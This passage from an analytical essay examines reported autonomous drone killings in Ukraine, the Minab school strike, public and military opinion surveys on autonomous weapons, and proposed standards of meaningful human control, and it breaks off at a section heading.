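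So the claim rests mainly on the code. Ukrainian officials say that they could read it because the module was not encrypted, and that it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Outsiders have had to rely on their account. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and that the published article contains no picture of the one that killed three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the modules. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that the company does not sell them in Russia but that resellers do. Russia had not publicly confirmed any of this when Outlook India reviewed the evidence.

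Russia was very likely testing drones of this kind over the city. Ukrainian officials date the Molniya tests to May, and investigators had found similar wreckage before the attack. It is less certain that the drone at the petrol station was one of these drones, though it flew in a group of about six that showed the same signs. It may never be clear whether it had already picked out a tank when it hit the wall.

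People chose the petrol station, and the software at most chose an object inside it, so the several headlines that called the drone "fully autonomous" may overstate what it did. American policy classed the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person had picked the group of vehicles, and a lawyer could argue that this drone was semi-autonomous for the same reason.

The three deaths were also not caused by software mistaking a civilian object for a military one. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. If its recogniser was working, it was looking for propane tanks there because people had trained it to recognise them and sent it to the station. Unless Ukraine's army was using the station, the attack was unlawful before the drone took off, and a better recogniser would only have helped the drone reach the tanks. Local air-defence officials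 say that Russia aimed such tests at petrol stations as well as at military recruitment offices. The people who chose the petrol station are responsible for that choice, regardless of how the drone was guided to it.

### The drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, a month before the strike, New Scientist published an article about killings by Ukrainian drones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reproduces the article's headline, which presents the killings as fact, although the evidence is much weaker than the headline suggests.

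At an event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a test carried out about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. He said ten small drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which software looked for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. Nobody could see what the drones saw or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

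Afterwards the unit sent piloted drones to inspect the area. Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of soldiers and one truck. OKO.press reports that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, that no recording shows the tested drones attacking, and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about it.

The soldiers may well have died as Kokhanovskyy says, but shells and human-piloted drones were also killing soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024, and someone who finds bodies afterwards can't easily tell which weapon killed them. Even on his account, nobody knows what most of the ten drones did. He also has a stake in the subject, because he develops automatic systems for intercepting Russian drones. When journalists asked about letting the systems work with full autonomy, he said he would like that very much.

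Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) more cautiously says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Whether it would be the first is debatable, because in 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode.

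If the story is true, the test is more troubling than the strike in Zaporizhzhia in one respect, because the target profile covered people, buildings and vehicles, which is almost everything an army might meet. The software did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so protecting civilians depended on the unit having picked an area with no civilians in it. Soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender had no protection.

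Ukrainian statements about current practice do not quite agree. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that the experiment was never repeated, because Ukraine's rules in effect forbid AI to make the final decision to strike. It quotes Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a drone regiment, as saying that his side does not use drones that choose and hit targets without an operator. But at the end of July Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea in recent months. He said it targeted fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians had died. The major may have been speaking only about operations like his own, or the tests may have had special permission.

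### Iran and the school in Minab

The American military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one every 86 seconds. Press reports said commanders used the Pentagon's Maven system, and some commentators took the pace as a sign that nobody could have checked the targets properly.

The number of targets attacked in a day doesn't show how long people studied each one, because planners can prepare the list over months or years and many people can work on it at the same time. The number would be the same whether each of a thousand targets got a week of study or 20 seconds. The rate would reveal more about targets found after the campaign began, because planners had little time to study those. The American figure doesn't separate them from targets prepared beforehand.

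On the same day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them schoolgirls. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry pointed to out-of-date intelligence about a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base.

The public does not know what part AI played in this, if any. Software may have proposed the building as a target, ranked it, or only stored a record that an analyst had entered years before. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old records long before they had automatic target recognition. If the press account is right, the failure was in the part of verification that Sari describes as assessing how reliable the information is. Software might have made that failure more likely by moving an old entry towards an attack before anyone reread it. It might also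 have prevented the failure if someone had used it to compare the record with recent satellite pictures. Nobody has shown that Minab was an AI atrocity, as critics call it, or that people made every decision, as officials say.

### A platoon leader's mistake

People also attack the wrong targets without any such software. Ray Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. His men were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was following them and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful sights, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

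Ramos had three reports that agreed, but they were less independent than they seemed, because the snipers and gunners were as tired as he was and presumably also expected an enemy nearby. If each report had been wrong one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three would have been wrong together only one time in a thousand. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake in a control room full of electronics.

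Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close combat on the ground. He says autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to work out which from the context. He argues that AI computes but does not judge, and that more data will not change this.

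His own story is odd evidence for this, because human judgement failed on the mountain despite every advantage he lists. An opponent could fairly ask why the next platoon leader should have the same power. The story does support the narrower claim that a machine could usefully have advised him, though that depends on the machine's design. A program that counted his three reports as three separate confirmations would have recommended firing with high confidence.

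The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos remembers immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Nobody had to trace the decision through programmers, labellers and officers. He could also explain what he had believed and why, and he still does 17 years later.

### How practice becomes a norm

None of these events changed a treaty, but they may still affect what armies regard as acceptable. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms come out of practice as well as out of public debate and law, where scholars usually look for them. Engineers and soldiers develop, test and use a weapon, often out of public view, and settle on a way of working with it. That way of working comes to seem normal, and then appropriate, before states have agreed on a standard.

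Air defence fits this account well. Armies and navies have operated systems like Phalanx and Patriot for decades, and few governments object that the operator has only seconds to stop a launch. Anyone who argues that a person must have time to think about each attack has to explain why those systems are acceptable. Meduza reports that both sides in Ukraine already widely use software that locks on to a target an operator has chosen and keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. Letting the software choose the target is then a fairly small technical step, and both sides are reportedly testing it. If Kokhanovskyy's and Fedorov's accounts are both right, Ukraine went from an isolated experiment to months of testing in about two years.

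Practice can also become stricter. After the shootdowns in Iraq, the Defense Science Board recommended more supervision by operators and less of the reliance on automatic operation that had led to them. Calling a practice a "norm" can also obscure whether it is adequate. Most armies may come to accept 20 seconds of checking, even though that may be too little to verify a target. In international law, state practice becomes binding custom only when states follow it because they believe the law requires or permits it. A test that a government declines to discuss is weak evidence of that belief.

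### Counting the decisions that went right

Accident reports rarely show how often these systems go wrong, because they describe the failures and leave out the occasions when the system or its crew did well.

Patriot is a partial exception. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, its batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down the two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of the 11 objects they engaged were friendly. But the Defense Science Board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions with some 60 Patriot units on the ground, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 missions.

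Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. A pilot deciding whether to fly would want the 1 in 20,000. A crew member with ten seconds to decide whether the "missile" on the screen is real would want something closer to the 18 per cent, which is good reason to hesitate. Knowing only that two aircraft had been lost would not be enough to calculate either figure.

A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. The *Vincennes* case disproves the claim that a person with the final say will always prevent a wrongful attack if the correct information is on board. The Patriot accidents also disprove the claim that a power of veto is enough. A good inquiry can also show how a failure happened, which is often more useful to a designer than a failure rate. The British investigators could recommend tighter criteria for classifying missiles without knowing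 how often the old criteria had worked.

Cases like these can't show whether machines or people make more mistakes. That would require comparing them in similar situations and counting correct decisions as well as errors. Many correct decisions go unrecorded because there is no accident to report when an operator looks at a marked pickup, sees a family and moves on, or when a recogniser prevents an attack by labelling a truck as civilian.

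News coverage distorts the sample further. Three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia may get only a paragraph if the drone had a human pilot, but they get more attention if the drone chose its own target. Nobody outside the Russian military knows how many self-targeting drones it had launched by July 2026, how many found their intended targets, or how many crashed. For Lavender, the public has a reported error rate from one sample, but no count of how many wrongly marked people officers removed from the list before an attack. Armies could supply much of this information by recording every target that a system proposes, what the operator did with it and what later turned out to be there. The last of these is the hardest to collect, because the strike may have killed everyone who could say what was there.

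## What surveys of the public and the military show

Norms may come from armies' practice, but campaigners against autonomous weapons appeal to the moral feelings of ordinary people, and the law of war gives them some support. At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a clause for cases that no treaty covers. Under a later version of the Martens clause, in Additional Protocol I, custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in such cases.

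No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that public revulsion counts against them in law under the Martens clause. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. Public opinion also matters to Sparrow's argument from respect, which depends on what most people regard as contempt.

### Can a poll measure conscience?

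One objection to treating survey answers as evidence of public conscience is that conscience involves reflection. Someone filling in an online survey may be thinking about autonomous weapons for the first time, for only a few seconds, and picturing something from a film. Majorities can also approve of cruelty in wartime, when the clause is most needed.

Claims about the public's conscience are partly claims about what the public thinks, so a poll can show that one is false. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 to find out whether revulsion at "killer robots" was as widespread as Human Rights Watch said. Most respondents opposed the weapons, and those who were unsure leaned towards caution. Some opponents of the campaign for a ban had said that only the military should make such decisions. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*,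 pointed out that military respondents were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all.

Millar and Moon, in *How to Engage the Public*, think that the Martens clause gives the public a say but that many polls are badly designed for finding out what the public thinks. This seems about right. Opposition in a poll is only weak evidence of a considered moral judgement, though wide support would seriously weaken any claim that the public was revolted.

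### The Ipsos polls

Campaigners most often quote figures from three online polls in which Ipsos asked people in many countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in general.

| Date | Countries | Opposed | Not opposed | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

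Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reports that opposition in the 2018 poll was strongest in Turkey (78 per cent), while support was strongest in India (50 per cent) and Israel (41 per cent). The last poll was the largest, with 20,505 adults, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for which Ipsos did the polling, stressed that majorities opposed fully autonomous weapons even in countries developing them, including Russia (58 per cent), the United States (55 per cent), China and Israel (both 53 per cent).

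These results show that opposition was common and fairly steady, but they are less precise than they look. Campaigners presented the rise from 56 to 61 per cent as growing opposition, although Ipsos had added three countries between the two surveys. Organisations also describe the same results differently. Ipsos describes the 22 per cent in 2018 as supporting the weapons, while Human Rights Watch describes them as "not opposed". Amnesty International USA says that the 61 per cent opposed "development", while Ipsos says "use". A person might want their country to develop a weapon as a deterrent and still hope that nobody uses it.

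Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) reports that almost three in four people across ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty prohibiting the weapons. Some of them might still want their own army to have such weapons if the treaty failed.

These findings are now dated. The last Ipsos poll in the series ended more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

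### When the question includes a war

Carpenter asked about autonomous weapons without describing a situation in which anyone would use them. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question with military circumstances added. According to Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Horowitz found that competition from other countries could increase public support for developing and using the weapons, and that support for using them also rose when they would protect soldiers.

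Carpenter objected to this approach in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Horowitz replied there with *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), in which he called her survey "path-breaking" and said it had been his starting point.

Their results are compatible, but it is hard to say which comes closer to measuring conscience. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons until he hears that they would save soldiers may never have had a firm conviction, or he may have given one up for an advantage, which a conscience is supposed to prevent. Horowitz's experiment can't distinguish these cases. Either way, opposition that weakens so readily is a poor basis for saying that the public conscience has already settled the matter.

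Researchers Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka in Prague then tested which worries matter most. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* summarises their experiment with a large sample of Americans. People were averse to autonomous weapons at first, but quickly came to favour them when, in the scenario, the machine was less likely to misidentify targets than a human-operated weapon. Mentioning command responsibility, or the idea that automated killing is undignified, had little effect.

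The three later repeated the work with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated support by using terrorists as the enemy, so they described the enemy as a terrorist group to some people and as an aggressive state to others. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the type of enemy made no significant difference. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, though overall support was higher in China.

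Participants in these experiments had to assume that the machine was as accurate as they were told. No one can assure a real commander of that in a new district. The results therefore show what many people would accept if the machine really made fewer mistakes, not whether they would accept the machines that armies have.

### Nine countries in January 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Jungherr and colleagues chose the uses to vary in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

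| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

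In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses on average and liked the autonomous lethal use least. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine did more. But people did not firmly reject even the autonomous lethal use. Its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

The 2026 survey doesn't show that opposition has softened since the older polls. Its question describes a defence system that destroys "enemy units", and it doesn't mention that the system could hit a bus. An average near 4 could also come from a country split between strong approval and strong disapproval.

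Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Agreement with these statements was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. People who agreed tended to support the autonomous lethal use less, but this link was less than a quarter as strong as the link between support and thinking that AI is good for society. People who expect AI to help the economy are more likely to accept a machine that kills by itself, which suggests that many people answer from a general feeling about AI.

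People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think AI is too powerful to leave to rivals, or may consider it important. The correlation could also arise because some people choose high ratings on most survey questions.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so two people in Germany could easily differ more than the average German and the average American do. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these systems.

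Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) charts opinion on AI and human control of weapons in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The text does not discuss the results or give the question and sample, so the poll adds little to the nine-country survey. The article also quotes a British official who thinks that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", which is the kind of consideration that raised support in Horowitz's experiment.

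### Officers and cadets

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko varied the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and other features to estimate how much each affected trust.

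On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Full autonomy reduced trust more when the purpose was a strike.

| What the description said | Average trust |
|---|---|
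| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had a much larger effect than autonomy, partly because the scenarios ranged from at most two deaths to very large numbers. International oversight increased trust compared with no regulation. Learning that China or Russia had adopted the technology did not sway the officers, though it did sway the public in Horowitz's experiment.

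One officer wanted accuracy above 95 per cent for a strike system with no human to hold accountable. When targets are rare, a recogniser can exceed 95 per cent overall accuracy even if most of the targets it reports are false. Another officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. An officer can trust a weapon in this sense but think it wrong to use, distrust it without any moral objection, or support it despite distrusting it. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support weapons they distrust because their superiors describe AI as decisive. His 2026 paper presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the descriptions included strikes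 and civilian deaths, so the results seem at least as relevant to targeting.

A month later he gave the survey to nearly 500 student cadets across the United States. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* reports that the cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is worrying because the rule of distinction applies just as strictly when a mission is going well. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight.

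In the podcast, Sparrow warns against assuming that the cadets are better judges because they grew up with computers. People who are used to a technology may have learned that the old fears were silly, or they may have stopped noticing what they lost.

### Machine judgement, error or accountability

The most common reason people give for opposing autonomous weapons is moral. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 66 per cent said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might fail technically. Amnesty's account of the nearly identical 2018 poll makes clear that such percentages are shares of those opposed. In 2018, 61 per cent were opposed and two-thirds of them raised the moral objection in this form, which is a large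 minority of about 40 per cent of everyone asked.

The Prague experiments seem to show the opposite, since mentioning the risk of error changed people's minds and mentioning dignity hardly did. But the two findings can be reconciled. A person who already thinks that machines should not kill learns nothing from a sentence about dignity, so her answer stays the same, while a sentence about the risk of error gives her a new fact. The small effect of mentioning dignity therefore does not prove that people don't care about it. However, many people switched to favouring the machine when it was more accurate, so their moral objection cannot have been absolute.

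The evidence on accountability is mixed. Peace Research Center Prague's *Autonomous Weapons and Ethical Judgments* describes an earlier experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in which Americans read about strikes that killed civilians. Respondents approved less of strikes by more autonomous weapons and thought them less ethical. But the degree of autonomy did not change how much they blamed the commanders and operators. These respondents therefore saw no gap in moral responsibility, though they might still doubt that a court would punish anyone.

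Expected error is the best-supported explanation of why opinion shifts. Some objection to machine killing probably remains when error is set aside, because respondents in 2026 still liked the autonomous system least even when told it would hit only enemy units. Some of them may not have believed this.

The questions also omit much of what the ethical arguments depend on. "Without human intervention" could describe a weapon that spends a week hunting people through a city or one that spends ten minutes searching an empty valley for tanks. Read literally, the Ipsos question might cover a ship's gun firing automatically at a missile, though few respondents would have had that in mind. The "human in the loop" item in the 2026 survey describes AI suggesting attack options but doesn't mention anyone checking them. None of these surveys asked whether it is acceptable for an officer to approve a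 machine's target after looking at it for 20 seconds.

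## Proposed standards and how they fare against the evidence

An officer who approves a machine's target after looking at it for 20 seconds has kept a human in the loop. A rule may or may not forbid this, depending on details that slogans about human control omit. Four questions cover most of those details: who decides what kinds of things the system treats as targets, how often it may be wrong, when a person last checks, and who is responsible if the wrong people die.

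Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a standard under which people must keep substantive control over each use of force. The advocacy group Article 36 began campaigning for it in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, partly because it is hard to oppose and partly because governments could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. Most of the proposals below are attempts to define "meaningful", though the first hardly depends on the idea.

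### As safe as a competent soldier

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) propose a standard of reliability rather than control, modelled on engineering. Regulators set a tolerance for a bridge, meaning how reliably it must stand up under stated conditions. If a well-built bridge falls in a storm far beyond those conditions, perhaps nobody did wrong. They think a state can fairly use lethal robots on similar terms, roughly that the robots put civilians at no greater risk than competent soldiers doing the same job would.

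Blame then depends on the tolerance. The manufacturer is responsible if a robot fails to meet the tolerance, the commander if the robot is used outside its stated conditions, and the regulator if the tolerance is too loose. Some deaths will be nobody's fault because they will occur even when all three have met these obligations.

This proposal usefully addresses error directly, but the comparison is harder to make than it sounds, because it matters whether one compares error rates or total errors. Suppose a district has 2,000 civilian lorries. A lookout examines 200 of them a day and mistakes 2 per cent for military vehicles, which makes 4 mistakes. A recogniser has half that error rate, but it examines all 2,000 and makes 20 mistakes. The average driver's daily risk of being mistaken for a soldier therefore rises from 0.2 to 1 per cent. Simpson and Müller care about how risk falls on civilians,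 so comparing totals seems right for them, and a machine can then fail the test simply because an army uses it more.

Different soldiers make different mistakes, but copies of the same program tend to make the same ones. Mislabelled training images could therefore cause the same kind of wrongful attack in twenty villages on one morning.

The comparison also holds only for the conditions in which it was made. The standard works well for incoming missiles. For a pickup on a road, public tests of recognisers don't measure what the standard requires, because they score recognisers on identifying the type of vehicle, and a competent soldier would also want to know who is using it.

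### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no numerical standard. American diplomats have explained that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon.

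The requirements that accompany the phrase are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. Systems like Phalanx that defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision don't need this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

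The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand, that clearly shows the state of the system, and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Accident evidence supports these rules well. The display on the USS *Vincennes* would arguably have failed them, since the crew had to work out for themselves whether the airliner was climbing. But the rules would have done little for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A better screen would still have shown the wrong classification, and the rules don't require a second source of information to check it against.

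The directive is permissive on the four questions. It leaves designers and commanders to define the target class and sets no figure for tolerable error. The last human check on an autonomous weapon may be at activation. Responsibility stays with named roles, because the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But an investigator would find it hard to prove that someone's judgement had fallen below an "appropriate" level that nobody had specified. The senior review could fill this gap for a particular weapon if officials wrote down what they considered appropriate and why.

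The wording may already have changed, because the June 2026 presidential memorandum allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended by late September.

### Rules about what sets the weapon off

Article 36 proposes to regulate the target profile. Its 2019 paper proposes banning weapons that can change their own target profile during use, weapons whose target profile nobody can effectively understand, and weapons that target people. Users of any other sensor-triggered weapon would have to understand it, take responsibility for it, and control where, when and for how long it operates.

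Some of the paper's approach has precedents. States already restrict landmines, impose duties on those who lay naval mines, and limit the number and active life of certain sensor-fuzed submunitions, while mostly leaving anti-missile guns unrestricted. The approach also covers weapons that a narrower definition would exclude. Germany had suggested confining the talks to machines that reason about a situation without pre-defined goals, which would have left out a simple weapon that attacks every warm engine in a town. Article 36 treats the kind of machine Germany described as a candidate for a ban, because it creates its own target profile.

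The paper's most difficult words are "effectively understood". A commander may believe that her weapon's profile is "tank" when it is responding partly to the grass, as the networks in Shaya's experiments did, and its developers may not know this either. Read strictly, the rule would ban many modern recognisers, but it would ban hardly any if a good test record counts as understanding. A reasonable middle position would require testers to find out what else triggers the weapon in the kind of place where the army plans to use it, because the commander needs to know what her weapon will hit more than how its software works.

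The paper also notes that a very narrow target profile misses real targets that look slightly unusual, while a crude one also matches things that aren't targets and so needs tighter limits on where it is used.

The ICRC has turned similar ideas into treaty language. It would ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and weapons that target people, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. In August 2026 it proposed a ban on developing or using any lethal autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would cover a weapon set to attack people on sight, as the drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly were, but not one that targets tanks, even though tanks have crews.

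The ICRC gives three reasons for this ban. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. If armies develop them, police forces may use them too, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. The weapons may also spread to armed groups and criminals. The first reason fits the evidence that surrender depends on signs even people misread. However, the ban would prohibit Wood's small armed drone, which would kill a few of the civilians in a command centre, but not a bomb that would kill them all.

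The ICRC also proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", because the status of other objects changes more easily. It gives the example of a bus that carried soldiers but has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Of the proposed limits on targets, this one fits the test results best, because a recogniser can sometimes establish an object's type. It would rule out autonomous attacks on pickups, even those carrying militiamen. Armies fighting insurgents, who own few tanks, would therefore lose much of the use of these weapons.

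The restriction governs what a commander may aim at, but a recogniser can still mistake a bulldozer for a tank. The limits on where and when the weapon may be used have to guard against such mistakes. Neither proposal gives a figure for acceptable error, and both allow the last compulsory check to come at launch, though the ICRC also wants users to be able to cancel an attack. Both hold people responsible for what the weapon does.

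### Five levels of control

Many governments accept that the amount of control should vary with the weapon. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, agree, but fear that states will use this flexibility to justify whatever they already do. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) they use a scale adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

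1. A person deliberates about particular targets before starting an attack.
2. Software offers several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects and attacks without any human involvement.

The stricter levels apply by default. Militaries may use a looser one only for weapons and uses that states have listed as exceptions in an international agreement. A ship's gun firing at missiles is an obvious candidate. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue for this default because people know so little about how these systems will behave, and tests of recognisers in new places are good evidence for their argument.

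They want a person to stop a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack, to be someone a criminal court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property. These purposes are more useful than the scale, which ranks formal powers without accounting for whether anyone can use them. An officer in Gaza who approved a name after 20 seconds was acting at level 3. An air-defence operator with a clear picture, a second radar and a full minute to veto would be at level 4, but would probably prevent more mistakes.

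A regulator could test whether the person is achieving the first purpose at each level by planting wrong targets and counting how many the person rejects. Officers who reject only 5 of 100 wrong targets are a poor safeguard at any level. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't specify an acceptable rate, and a treaty probably couldn't either, but an army could publish its own.

The rule about exceptions may also be too strict to last. If states had to agree on the exceptions by consensus, a single hostile government could block the one for ships' guns, and no navy would switch its guns off for that reason.

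### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines control without mentioning a loop. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is that person's own. The paper extends this theory to machines through two conditions.

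The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person, involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

By this definition, an officer can press the button for every attack and still lack meaningful control if the system's suggestions respond to something he doesn't know about. A crew can also have meaningful control over a missile-defence gun that fires automatically. The definition describes the Patriot accidents better than a count of the seconds operators had to decide.

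Tracking also helps interpret the experiments with blanked-out pictures. A commander's reason for attacking is the tank in the field, not the length of the grass. A recogniser that relies on the grass is therefore outside her control in this sense, even if it scores 98 per cent. Testers can check for this by changing one thing in the scene at a time and seeing whether the answer changes when it should.

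It is less clear whose reasons the system has to track. If Ukrainian officials are right about the drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, it responded quite well to the reasons of the people who sent it to find propane tanks. If those reasons count, a weapon can be under meaningful human control while being used to murder people. If only good moral reasons count, the weapon must respond to the moral claims of civilians, and present recognisers do that only indirectly, through people's choices about where and when to send them. The first reading seems better on balance, because people can control a weapon and still use it wrongly, but it means that human control isn't enough to make a weapon acceptable.

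Tracing is difficult in practice because it requires one person to understand both the network and the district, and that knowledge is split between the engineer, who has never seen the district, and the commander, who doesn't know the network. An army could meet this condition by training the commander in the recogniser's known failures, or by keeping a specialist beside her who can refuse a launch. Neither condition sets an error rate or a time for the last check.

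### Orders written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on military autonomy, proposes an "advance control directive" for operations that are too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to stay attentive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out which treatments she would accept if she became unable to decide. Commanders would deliberate beforehand about what an autonomous system may do in given circumstances, and would formally authorise it. They would exercise command by writing the directive, even if nobody could control the system minute by minute.

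The directive would settle two of the four questions unusually well, because it would specify the target class and show investigators who had signed. It could also state how many mistakes the commander expected, but only if this were explicitly required. The last compulsory check could come at the signature, possibly weeks before the attack.

Lieblich and Benvenisti would call this bound discretion that is better documented, and the medical comparison partly supports them. A patient's directive governs her own treatment, whereas the people the weapon might kill have not consented to anything. Doctors also read the directive at the bedside and can notice that it doesn't fit what has happened. The idea is strongest where circumstances can hardly change, as when a missile is approaching a ship. For a patrol of several weeks, the directive would need an expiry date and someone with a duty to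 reread it.

### Software that marks what to spare

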